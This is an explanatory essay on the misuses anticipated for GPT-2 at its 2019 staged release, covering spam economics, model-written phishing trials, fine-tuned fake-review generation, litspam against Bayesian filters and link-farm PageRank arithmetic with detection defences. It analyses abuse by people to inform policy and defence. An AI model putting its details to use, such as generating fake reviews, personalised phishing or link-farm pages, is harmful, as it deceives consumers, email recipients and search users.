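# Spam, search manipulation and fake consensus: the misuses expected of GPT-2 and the 2019 debate over its staged release

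## GPT-2 and the misuses OpenAI expected

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that can write text because it is trained to predict the next word. OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. Given a sentence or two, the largest version could continue for a page or more in often coherent English. OpenAI feared misuse, so it withheld that version. It published a small one, then larger ones over the next nine months (a staged release), and by November 2019 anyone could download all of them.

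Three kinds of abuse came up repeatedly in the debate that followed. The most familiar is spam, along with phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Web spam means pages made to manipulate search rankings rather than to serve readers. Astroturfing means faking grassroots support for a view, product or policy, now mostly through accounts that pretend to be separate people. All of this went on long before GPT-2, with text that people wrote by hand or stitched together from templates. In 2019, people worried about what would happen once producing the text cost almost nothing.

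### How GPT-2 produces text

The technical paper came out with the announcement. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, treat a text $x$ as a string of symbols $s_1, \ldots, s_n$, which are words or pieces of words, and break its probability into a chain:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability the model gives to one symbol, based on everything before it, and the formula doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. In training, the program compares its prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model) to make the right word a little more probable next time. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, over ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. To write, GPT-2 picks a word from its own prediction, adds it to the text and predicts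 again.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to, and included a page only if the link had earned at least 3 "karma", Reddit's tally of other users' votes. The team chose pages this way because existing scrapes of the web, though enormous, contained a lot of unintelligible text, and paying people to sort it would have been very expensive. From 45 million links they got slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. They left out Wikipedia and anything linked after December 2017. The resulting text leaned towards prose that people share and argue over online, which a spammer or propagandist would also want to imitate.

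Most of the dispute over release was about the weights, the trained values of the model's parameters. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. For example, someone with GPT-2's weights on their own computer could type the opening line of a hotel review and have the model complete it ten thousand times, and OpenAI could neither see this nor stop it. If they could only use a demonstration on OpenAI's website, they would have to go through OpenAI for each review.

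Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of Amazon reviews, and the resulting model could write a review to match a given product category and star rating. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing GPT-2, presents this as a sign of how much finer control over the output could become. The same system could produce fake reviews with little change, and when OpenAI updated the post in May, it listed the review generator among the things it had considered in deciding what to release.

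The text a model produces also depends on the sampling method, the rule for picking each next word from the model's predictions. If the text so far is "The food at the hotel was", the model might give "excellent" a probability of 40%, "good" 30% and "cold" 20%, with the last 10% spread over thousands of other words. Always taking the most likely word would produce the same review every time, and such text tends to repeat itself. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely words and picks among them at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so with k = 2 it would pick "excellent" about 57% of the time and "good" the rest. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely words until their combined probability reaches a set share. At 90% it keeps three words here, but it might keep one where the next word is obvious and hundreds where many words would fit. A further setting, temperature, makes the choice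 more or less random.

The random draw makes bulk text possible, since one prompt can produce any number of different texts. Radford and colleagues print six continuations of the same blog post about a mint chocolate cake. One turns into a recipe for meringue cookies, and another into a complaint about how long the batter takes to mix.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. It later wrote on its *gpt-2* code page that the parameter counts in the paper and the first post "were wrong due to an error". As a result, writing from 2019 often uses two names for the same model.

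| Size | Count first given | Corrected count | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 117 million | 124 million | 12 |
| Medium | 345 million | 355 million | 24 |
| Large | 762 million | 774 million | 36 |
| Largest | 1,542 million | about 1.5 billion | 48 |

### What the text was like

The best-known GPT-2 sample is a news story about unicorns. A person wrote the first two sentences, in which a scientist finds a herd of unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes and the unicorns speak perfect English. GPT-2 wrote the rest, including an evolutionary biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz, quotations from him, and a theory about where the animals came from. The text reads like a wire story, but it names the species after "their distinctive horn" and in the next sentence calls the animals "four-horned". OpenAI picked this sample as the best of ten, all generated using top-k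 sampling with k = 40.

OpenAI estimated that it took a few tries to get a good sample from GPT-2. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. OpenAI listed its faults as repetition, sudden changes of topic, and failures to model the world, such as descriptions of fires burning under water.

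The unselected samples in the paper's appendix are a better guide to GPT-2's usual output than the unicorn story. Asked to continue a history of an American army company, the largest model introduces a Captain Dall, born in 1829 "during the Revolution", who joins the army in 1836, at about seven years old. Another prompt is part of an article on Muslim Spain, which the smallest model continues with a Spanish Empire in the ninth century BC and a King Alfred II of Sweden. The largest model keeps to the Reconquista and sounds like an encyclopedia, but it describes a Ferdinand IX winning the Battle of Poitiers in March 1189, which never happened. In this pair at least, the larger model improved on the smaller one's style much more than on its accuracy.

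GPT-2 also scored poorly on factual tasks. It answered 4.1% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, and its summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. OpenAI wrote in the model's documentation that such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction", so it did not support any use that required the text to be true. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, quotes the passage on its GPT-2 page.

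That rules out many honest uses but far fewer dishonest ones. A fake review only needs to sound like a customer wrote it, and a page written to rank in search results may never have a careful reader. The notes on the code page warn that the text is often wrong in subtle ways, which takes "more than a quick read" to notice, but most reviews and forum posts only get a quick read.

GPT-2 was also not mostly copying its training text. Radford and colleagues checked how many eight-word runs in its output also appeared in that text. For most samples, under 1% did, compared with a median of 2.6% for real articles the model had never seen. Famous passages were an exception, and the model could recite the Gettysburg Address, which occurs about forty times in the training text. A filter that checks for known passages would therefore have caught little of GPT-2's output.

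### The list of 14 February 2019

The announcement named some good uses, including writing assistants and better speech recognition, and four malicious ones: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI left the list open to uses it could not yet foresee. It said that the technology, together with fake images, audio and video, was making it cheaper to produce fake content and run disinformation campaigns.

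OpenAI's list includes spam but not search manipulation or fake consensus, although "faked content to post on social media" comes close. A single faked post misleads readers about who wrote it, but thousands that agree with one another also mislead them about public opinion. Commentators soon raised this problem. Ten days after the announcement, Rickerby (2019) warned in *Machine-generated text is about to break the internet* that astroturfed campaigns could fill platforms and that existing ways to spot spam and fake profiles could become useless overnight. He had no measurements of GPT-2 to support this forecast, but he did have experience with detection. In 2014 he had spent weeks searching 42,000 posts on a single New Zealand political blog for traces of hidden authors.

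OpenAI briefly mentions web spam in the report that accompanied the final release in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sorts possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier consists of curious or ideologically driven people with few skills, and the highest includes groups such as state-sponsored hackers. The middle tier consists of people with moderate programming ability who might build a malicious product, "such as tools for webspam", or spambots for forums and social media. The report does not explain how a page of generated text would affect a search ranking.

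### Where the reasoning came from

A year before GPT-2, 26 researchers from universities, OpenAI and elsewhere published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a long survey of how people might abuse AI over the next five years or so. It built on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement (Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei) were among the survey's authors. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) pointed out in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the survey's lead author now worked at OpenAI and had been heavily involved in the decision about GPT-2's release. In the survey, Brundage, Avin and colleagues had asked whether researchers should sometimes hold back or delay a publication for security reasons, as people who find flaws in software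 already do.

Brundage and colleagues call a system efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Their central argument is that when a system with both properties takes over work that an attack used to need people for, more attackers can carry out the attack, each can do so more often, and targets that were not worth attacking before become worth attacking.

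Phishing is their standard example. An attacker normally has to choose between scale and effectiveness. A generic message fools almost nobody but is still profitable because so many people receive it. Spear phishing, where the attacker studies one person and writes something that person will believe, works much better but takes skilled work for every victim. Automating the research and writing eases this trade-off. The attacker might not even need to speak the victim's language.

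Brundage and colleagues also mentioned fake consensus, in half a sentence, expecting AI to help people "mislead the public about the degree of support for certain perspectives". They noted that the political bots of the time were often quite primitive, with one person running many accounts by hand or with very simple automation. The idea of AI-generated fake consensus was therefore available to OpenAI in 2019, but OpenAI didn't include it in its short list of misuses.

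GPT-2 clearly meets the definitions on scale. In May 2019 OpenAI published a dataset with around 250,000 samples for each model and sampling setting. Its efficiency is more doubtful, because if half the samples on a good topic are unusable, somebody has to read them all and throw out the bad ones. In November, Solaiman and colleagues still thought it was difficult to get consistently convincing template messages from the model without substantial human oversight. Reading is quicker than writing, so this still saves work, but paying someone to check every message is a serious expense for an operation that sends millions.

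The labour argument also assumes that writing was what held the abuser back. Brookings, the Washington think tank, described GPT-2 as a way to produce fake news "without requiring an army of human copywriters". Where such an army exists, the saving is obvious, but plenty of abuse never needed one. If a text costs $W$ to write and goes to $N$ people, the writing costs $W/N$ per person, which is already practically zero for an afternoon's work sent to a million inboxes. Free text saves money only where the texts have to differ: a reply fitted to each victim, a page for each search phrase, or a separate voice for each invented citizen.

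Even in these misuses, writing is only one task among several. A spammer also needs addresses and a way past the filters. Someone manipulating search results needs other sites to link to the pages, and someone faking a movement needs accounts that look as though real people have used them for a while. GPT-2 provides none of these. For each of the three misuses, the question is therefore which steps were limited by the cost of human writing and which by something else.

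## Spam, phishing and fake reviews

To make money from bulk email, someone has to write a message, send it, get it past the filters, get a response and collect. Whether this pays depends on four quantities:

$$\text{profit} = N \times (r \times v - c)$$

Here $N$ is the number of messages, $r$ the share that get a response, $v$ the value of a response to the sender, and $c$ the cost per message, including the cost of writing it. A language model can lower $c$ by making writing cheaper, and might also raise $r$ by writing messages that are more persuasive or harder to filter.

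### What one spam campaign earned

Outsiders rarely learn these numbers, but Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured them in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam on its operators' orders. They altered some of the messages already passing through the network so that the links led to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy counted the people who tried to buy something, without taking their card details.

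| Step | Number over 26 days | Compared with the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Emails addressed | 347,590,389 | |
| Accepted by the receiving mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 1 in 7,860 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The 28 orders make $r$ about one in 12.4 million. They would have come to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. The pharmacy probably kept around half of each sale and paid the rest to the spammer, which makes $v$ about $49. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million messages at the time, and a million messages brought in about $3.93. Over the whole campaign, the formula gives a loss of roughly $26,000.

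Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway. Kanich and colleagues calculated that delivery would have to be 20 times cheaper for the campaign to be profitable, and suspected that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves and so paid nobody for delivery. They observed only about 1.5% of the network, so total sales may have been around $7,000 a day. They warned strongly against applying their response rates to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a very small sample. The proportions are still useful because they differ so much.

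If the pharmacy message cost $100 to write and went out in 348 million emails, the writing cost 29 cents per million emails, compared with $80 for delivery. GPT-2 could have saved the spammer only the 29 cents, because sending everybody the same message took almost no writing labour. It also wouldn't have mattered much that half of GPT-2's samples were bad, since one person could read ten and pick the best to send.

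Better wording could have done more by raising $r$, but most of the losses came before anyone read the emails. Mail servers never accepted three quarters of them. In the researchers' test accounts, roughly one Storm pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, and none did at Hotmail. Some of this filtering is based on the text, but much of it is based on the sender, and better wording can't get a message past that. Of the infected machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a blacklist of addresses known for spam. Those not already listed were typically added an hour and a half after receiving their instructions.

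What a message offered also greatly affected how many people responded. Another Storm campaign advertised postcard software that actually infected the computer. About one email in 265,000 led someone to run it, nearly 50 times the response rate for the pharmacy campaign. The postcard software was free, and Storm's operators came up with the offer without a language model.

### Making every message different

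A spam filter that has learned to recognise one message can block every identical copy, so Storm was already varying its emails slightly in 2008. Its software filled slots in templates with words from lists. GPT-2 could plausibly reword messages better than these templates did.

Spammers had an odder method too. Brunton (2013), in *Spam*, a history of the subject, describes "litspam", emails padded with chopped-up literature to confuse Bayesian filters. A filter of this kind learns how often each word occurs in spam and in real mail, then combines the evidence from all the words $w_i$ in a new message:

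$$\frac{P(\text{spam} \mid \text{words})}{P(\text{real} \mid \text{words})} = \frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{real})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{real})}$$

If a message has one word that is 1,000 times as common in spam as in real mail, adding ten words that are each half as common in spam multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 1/1,024, which cancels out the incriminating word. Spammers first tried random words from the dictionary. Most of these are rare, so the filter had little evidence about them, and each one barely changed the odds. Spammers needed natural language full of everyday words, and they could take as much as they wanted for free from out-of-copyright books. Brunton traced one 45-word message to four sources, among them Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Lost World* and Sinclair Lewis's *Main Street*.

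Litspam could also do damage after it was caught. When a user marked it as spam, the filter began treating the ordinary words in it as signs of spam and became slightly more likely to discard real mail.

Litspam was gibberish to human readers, which made it a warning sign. A language model can use the same everyday words in sentences that make sense, so the same text could get past the filter and seem plausible to the reader. This was an advantage over anything spammers had in 2008, but only against filters that classify mail mainly by its words.

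Filtering also raised $v$, the value of each response. Brunton argues that once filters caught most sales pitches, a few dollars' profit on a bottle of pills could no longer support the business. The spammers who remained turned to phishing, identity theft and malware, where a single success might bring in thousands of dollars. When a response is worth that much, it can make sense to spend money on each message, including on tailoring it to the recipient.

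### Fitting a message to one person

Software could already write targeted phishing messages three years before GPT-2. Seymour and Tully (2016), of the security company ZeroFox, presented SNAP_R at the Black Hat security conference in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*. SNAP_R was a neural network that wrote phishing tweets to particular people, and they had trained it on messages from authorised phishing tests. According to The Register (2016), it took its topics from the target's own posts and from those of people the target followed or retweeted. Bisson, in *How to spear-phish Twitter users with greater success*, reported that its makers put the success rate at between 30% and 66%.

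Twitter was an easy place to try this. Tweets are short and casual, and people were used to shortened links that hide where they lead, so the network never had to write a coherent paragraph. SNAP_R used the target's timeline to personalize its tweets. GPT-2 wrote far better English than SNAP_R, but it had no information about the target, and an attacker would still have needed a separate program to collect it.

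### Fake reviews

The labour argument is stronger for fake reviews. A hotel can't post the same review five hundred times, so each fake needs its own text, and the work per review doesn't shrink as the number grows. Before language models, the usual method was to pay a crowd of people to write them.

Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, tested how well GPT-2 could replace that crowd. They fine-tuned the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, on 3.6 million Amazon reviews and, separately, on 560,000 reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses. Given a real review as a prompt, the model produced 20 new ones. A second model then classified each new review as positive or negative, so that an attacker could discard those that didn't match the original. 67% of the Amazon fakes and 68% of the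 Yelp fakes matched.

They then showed short extracts to 80 volunteers, who rated the fluency of each on a scale from 1 to 5. In a second task, the volunteers saw one real review and three fakes and picked the one they thought was real.

| | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency of real reviews | 2.95 | 3.49 |
| Fluency of fine-tuned GPT-2 reviews | 3.23 | 3.30 |
| Correct picks (chance is 25%) | 25.9% | 28.3% |

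The volunteers did little more than guess, partly because real reviews are often badly written. On Amazon, the real reviews scored lower than the fakes. The test also favored GPT-2 because the volunteers saw only the first three sentences of each review, before the text could drift far. In one sample, GPT-2 started from a complaint about a shop that refused to take back a shirt with a hole in it, and produced a complaint about a rude manager encountered while picking up a blouse. The hole and the refused return are gone, but the text is still usable as a one-star review of a shop. The same drift would matter more on a product page, where readers want to know about the product.

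Detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text, did better than people. The best combination of them had an equal error rate of 22.5%, meaning that it missed 22.5% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 22.5% of the real reviews when set so that the two rates were equal. If 100 of 1,000 reviews on a site were fake, it would catch about 78 of them but also flag about 200 real ones, so the site could not delete reviews on that basis alone.

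Adelani and colleagues described this as an attack that people with little skill could carry out. That seems fair, since they used a public model and training code they found online, though fine-tuning on the Amazon reviews took two weeks. They never posted the reviews, so they didn't test whether a site would have trusted the accounts behind them. Even so, of the abuses in this section, fake reviews are where the small GPT-2 model most clearly saved abusers work.

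### Little use before ChatGPT

Few people seem to have used GPT-2 in these ways at the time. By November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had seen people discuss using it for spam and phishing, but had found nobody writing code or instructions for either.

In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a successor with 175 billion parameters, and gave a longer list of possible misuses. The list still included misinformation, spam and phishing, and added the abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting, which means inventing a story to get someone to hand over information or access. OpenAI thought many of these misuses were limited by the need for people who could write well enough. It still knew of no successful use by the low- and medium-skilled groups it was watching, and the threat analysts it consulted had noticed no change in what state-backed groups were doing.

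OpenAI's explanation was that the models were unreliable. If a bot writes sensibly 99% of the time, somebody still has to catch the other 1%, which limits how far the operation can grow. This is convincing for a fake persona, which one bizarre post can expose, but much less so for bulk email. If 1% of a spammer's messages are nonsense, $r$ falls by about 1%, which hardly matters when more than 99.99% of messages fail anyway. Spammers probably ignored GPT-2 and GPT-3 because they already had templates, and a model that was awkward to steer would have saved them almost nothing.

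### Who writes spam now

This changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was cheap, and anyone could tell it in plain words what to write. The best measurement comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda. The researchers ran detectors of AI-generated text on unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails from before ChatGPT, so the researchers could estimate each detector's false alarm rate from how many of those emails it flagged.

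Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that language models were writing 51% of spam by April 2025. The share was 14% for business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker typically asks a senior employee for a money transfer. *SoK* (2025), a survey of phishing with language models, repeats a much higher figure from the security company KnowBe4, which claims that 82% of phishing emails involve such models. Barracuda's figures are easier to trust because of the check against older mail. They have probably gone up since April 2025.

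Text generators save spammers little on writing, and spammers used them largely for other things. Barracuda found groups of spam emails that looked like rewordings of a single message, and suggests that attackers were testing which version got past filters and drew more clicks. Storm had already used word lists to get past filters in 2008. The machine-written emails Barracuda found were more formal than those written by people and had fewer grammatical mistakes, which helps a sender whose English is poor, but they were no more urgent in tone. Hao told Columbia Engineering, the university's engineering school, that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

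The 51% therefore measures only how spammers write. If a spammer replaces a million clumsy human-written emails with a million tidy machine-written ones, the machine-written share rises from zero to 100%, but the amount of spam stays the same. Victims lose more only if $N$, $r$ or $v$ rises, and the detectors measured none of these.

### Whether the messages work better

Controlled trials measure something close to $r$, although they count clicks rather than losses. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports a trial with 112 people in which generic phishing emails got 19–28% of recipients to click, emails written by GPT got 30–44%, and emails that followed an expert method called the V-Triad got 69–79%.

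The largest trial of personalised messages is more realistic. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. For 3,310 of them, small, freely available models gathered public information from the web and wrote each person a separate email. Of these people, 10.0% clicked. Among people who received a generic email, 3.7% clicked if a model had written it and 4.1% if a person had. The researchers also wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, and 24.2% of those who received one clicked.

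The two generic results are directly relevant to the fears of 2019. When everyone got the same message, it made no real difference whether a person or a machine wrote it, as the economics of spam would suggest. Personalising the messages, however, nearly tripled the click rate in this trial.

But the people with the most material about them online clicked less than the others. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and left specific details out of the emails. The models had at most about 14 billion parameters, and the best ones available in late 2026 would probably do better.

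Each personalised email written by machine cost a little under 3 cents. Writing 100 manually took nearly 12 hours, so at a wage of $25 an hour they would cost about $3 each. The manual emails had a higher click rate, but each click still cost about 40 times as much as a click on a machine-written email. Automation has considerably eased the trade-off between scale and effectiveness that Brundage and colleagues described in 2018.

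At three cents each, however, a million personalised emails cost $30,000, hundreds of times what a spammer paid to deliver a million emails in 2008. Personalising 100 emails costs about $3 and brings about six more clicks than a generic message, or about 50 cents per extra click. That is probably worth paying for an attacker who wants company passwords, but a pill seller would lose money, since a visit to Storm's pharmacy site was worth about 13 cents to the sender. The campaigns are 18 years apart and a click means something different in each, but the comparison suggests that cheap personalisation matters much more for fraud than for ordinary spam.

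Attackers don't seem to have made much use of personalisation yet. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares model-written emails, based on the targets' social media, with real spear-phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Language models judged 75–92% of the model-written emails to be personalised, but only 8.6% of the real ones. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026), by contrast, describes job roles, reporting structures and social media activity as frequent features of phishing emails, but gives no rate for them.

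The total number of attacks isn't a good measure of harm either. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cites the Anti-Phishing Working Group's count of 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025 as evidence that phishing remains a high-volume threat, but the count doesn't show how many of the attacks a model wrote or how many succeeded. Losses are also very unevenly spread. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by Barracuda that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. Business email compromise has the highest median losses of the complaints that *Engineered Persuasion* discusses, and people were still writing most of it in April 2025.

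## Generated websites that raise search rankings

Web spam draws visitors through search engines, whereas email spam is sent to people who never asked for it. Someone searches for a cheap hotel or a remedy for back pain, clicks on one of the first results, and lands on a page that exists only to catch such clicks. The page's owner earns money from advertisements or sales, so a high ranking can be worth a lot.

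In 2019 OpenAI mentioned tools for web spam but didn't explain how generated text would help a website rank higher. Some people suspected that it was holding back the largest model for publicity. In *GPT-2: Why Didn't They Release It?*, a video published on the YouTube channel Computerphile on 24 July 2019, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggests why OpenAI's decision might not just have been a PR stunt. Readers can check part of the danger of search manipulation against Google's original ranking method, which its founders published.

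### PageRank

Search engines that relied on matching keywords returned a lot of junk. In 1998 Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described a prototype called Google that also used the links between pages. They treated a link as a kind of citation. If many pages link to a page, or a few important ones do, it is probably worth reading. PageRank turns this into a number:

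$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{q \to p} \frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

$PR(p)$ is the PageRank of page $p$, and $N$ is the total number of pages. The sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$, and $L(q)$ is the number of links on $q$. A page's rank is divided equally among its links, so a page with ten links passes a tenth of its rank through each. The damping factor $d$, usually 0.85, then reduces that amount. The first term gives every page a small rank even if no other page links to it.

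Brin and Page printed the first term as $1-d$, but they also wrote that the ranks add up to one, which requires dividing that term by $N$. Later authors generally do so.

The formula describes an imaginary "random surfer", who starts on a random page and clicks on links until bored, then jumps to another random page. With $d$ = 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time and jumps the other 15%, so there are five or six clicks between jumps on average. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there, and the average page has a PageRank of $1/N$.

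The definition is circular, since each page's rank depends on the ranks of other pages. A computer therefore starts by giving all pages the same rank, then repeatedly applies the formula to the latest ranks until they hardly change. In 1998 a medium-sized workstation could rank 26 million pages this way in a few hours.

### A farm of a thousand pages

The first term gives every page $(1-d)/N$ merely for existing, and someone who owns many pages can exploit this by directing all these small amounts to one of them. A group of pages built for this purpose is called a link farm.

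Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out which arrangement raises the target page most. In one of the best, $k$ supporting pages each have a single link, which goes to the target, and the target links back to all of them. Suppose that no outside page links to the farm, and call the target's rank $t$ and the rank of each supporting page $b$. The PageRank formula then gives two equations:

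$$b = \frac{1-d}{N} + \frac{d\,t}{k} \qquad\qquad t = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\,k\,b$$

Putting the first into the second and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{(1-d)(dk+1)}{N(1-d^2)} = \frac{dk+1}{(1+d)N}$$

This matches the first theorem in their paper, where the damping factor is called $c$. For $d$ = 0.85 and $k$ = 1,000, the target's rank is $851/1.85 = 460$ times that of the average page.

The target's links back to the supporting pages account for much of this. A surfer who reaches the target clicks through to a supporting page, where the only link leads back to the target, and so keeps returning until the next random jump. Farms can also raise each other's rankings, as the last row of the table shows.

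| Arrangement | Rank of the target (average page = 1) |
|---|---|
| No page links to the target | 0.15 |
| 1,000 pages link to the target, which has no links | 128 |
| The target also links back to all 1,000 pages | 460 |
| Two farms of 1,000 pages, whose targets link only to each other | 851 each |

A link farm moves rank to one page without creating any. When that page has 460 times the average rank, each of the 1,000 supporting pages has about 0.54 times the average. The farm's 1,001 pages together have exactly as much rank as 1,001 average pages, with almost half of it on the one page.

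A rank 460 times the average is also less impressive than it sounds, because the average web page is very obscure. Mass-produced pages can substitute for links from highly ranked pages, but it can take a large farm to match a few good links. If outside pages pass a total rank of $\lambda$ to the target (before damping), they raise its rank by as much as $\lambda N/(1-d)$ extra supporting pages would. Suppose a page with 1,000 times the average rank has 50 links, one of them to the target. Then $\lambda$ is $20/N$, and that link raises the target's rank as much as about 133 supporting pages would.

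### What the text is for

Supporting pages raise a target page's PageRank only if the search engine indexes and keeps them. The PageRank formula does not include text, so in principle a thousand blank pages would be enough to raise the target's rank. However, if the search engine discards 900 of the thousand as copies or gibberish, that rank falls from 460 times the average to about 46.

A spammer therefore needs a thousand texts that look like ordinary writing and differ from one another and from the rest of the web. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina write that the size of a farm is limited by domain registration, hosting, hardware and time. Writing the pages properly would take by far the most time. *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, a study by the search marketing firm Graphite, puts the price of a human-written article meant to rank well at hundreds of dollars.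 A thousand would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, far too much for pages that aren't meant to be read.

Spammers looked for cheaper text instead. The slides for the 2005 talk by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina show examples, including a bland passage on how pet shops commonly carry aquarium fish, parakeets, hamsters and fancy rats. Google's spam policies list other ways to produce such text: copying pages from other sites, replacing words with synonyms, running text through automatic translation, combining pieces of several pages, and stringing search keywords together into nonsense.

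Copied text, templates and strings of keywords can all be detected. A duplicate filter typically cuts each page into short pieces, turns every piece into a number and looks for the same numbers on other pages. It catches copied text immediately, and a template with a few words swapped still matches in most places. GPT-2's text would mostly have passed, since the model copied little from its training text. Its output also made sense from one sentence to the next, unlike strings of keywords. The occasional false claim or change of subject hardly matters on a page whose only purpose is to hold a link. GPT-2 could have saved link farm builders more money on writing the text than on any other step.

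Generated text can also attract search visitors without a link farm. A page can only rank for searches it matches, so someone who wants visitors from ten thousand different searches needs roughly ten thousand pages. As with fake reviews, the work per page doesn't shrink as the number grows. Many of these searches are so specific that few other pages compete for them, so a page might do reasonably well even with a low PageRank. But people read these pages, so the text has to be good enough to keep them there until they click on something.

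### Defences based on links

Better text doesn't help a website when a search engine ranks pages by where their links come from. In 1998, Brin and Page described a version of PageRank in which the random surfer could jump only to a chosen group of pages instead of to any page on the web, which they thought could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". TrustRank, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina developed with Jan Pedersen in 2004, uses the same basic idea. People first check a set of sites by hand, and trust then spreads from those sites along their links.

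For a link farm, this removes the $(1-d)/N$ that each page got for existing. The only rank left for the target is

$$t = \frac{d\lambda}{1-d^2}$$

where $\lambda$ now counts only rank that started from the trusted sites. If no outside page links to the farm, the target's rank is zero, whether the farm has a thousand pages or a million and however well they read.

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also used the difference between the two calculations to find farms. If a site has a high ordinary PageRank but loses nearly all of it when the surfer can only jump to known good pages, the rank probably came from a farm. They tried this on the August 2003 index of AltaVista, a search engine well known at the time. The method flagged about 25,000 of 31 million sites, and around 95% of the flagged sites were targets of very large farms.

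Other defences rely on link patterns. Link farms built by software often contain huge numbers of pages with exactly the same number of links, a pattern that is rare among ordinary pages. Spammers can avoid detection by making their farms irregular, but they lose some rank by doing so. A search engine can also look for groups of pages that raise each other's rank, but this also catches innocent groups, such as bloggers who often link to one another.

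None of these methods stops a spammer who gets real links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina mention web directories and unmoderated bulletin boards as places to get them. A language model might help a little, since a sensible comment containing a link is less likely to be deleted than an obvious advertisement, and a blogger might link to a generated article that looks useful. Still, someone has to decide to add the link or leave it up, and GPT-2 could not force that decision.

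PageRank was also never the only factor in Google's rankings. Even the prototype considered how close together the search words were on a page, whether they were in large or bold type, and what words other sites used when linking to it. By 2024 Google described a variety of signals and systems that mostly rank individual pages, along with some signals for whole sites. A farm that escaped every filter in 2019 would have changed only one of many inputs. The figure of 460 illustrates how the attack works, but it is very little help in estimating how far a page would have climbed in Google's results.

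### A GPT-2 detector as a quality filter

In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google tested OpenAI's GPT-2 detector as a text-only filter on 500 million English web pages. They wanted to know whether the pages it rated as likely machine-written were also badly written.

Two people rated the language quality of 105 long pages, a third with the lowest detector scores, a third from the middle and a third with the highest. The correlation between their ratings and the detector's scores was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A conventional spam classifier reached 0.45 on the same pages, although it was at a disadvantage because it was trained on email spam. The detector was trained only to tell GPT-2's text from human text, without any examples of bad web pages.

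Bahri and colleagues then read the pages with the highest scores. Some looked like English that had been translated into another language and back. Others were pages from sites selling essays to students, strings of keywords, or pornographic pages with long passages of hidden nonsense, perhaps to attract search engines. One low-quality example mixes what looks like a story about an emperor's army with phrases people might type into a search engine, such as "how to lose weight by swimming laps".

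A lot of web spam at that time was unintelligible, and even the small GPT-2 model could have written something much more readable. But the detector that flagged this spam had also learned to recognise GPT-2 text. It correctly classified 85% of the samples in a test set that was half human and half GPT-2 text. A spammer who switched from keyword strings to GPT-2 would therefore often still have produced text that the detector flagged. However, the detector was part of a research project, which doesn't establish that Google's search engine used such a filter.

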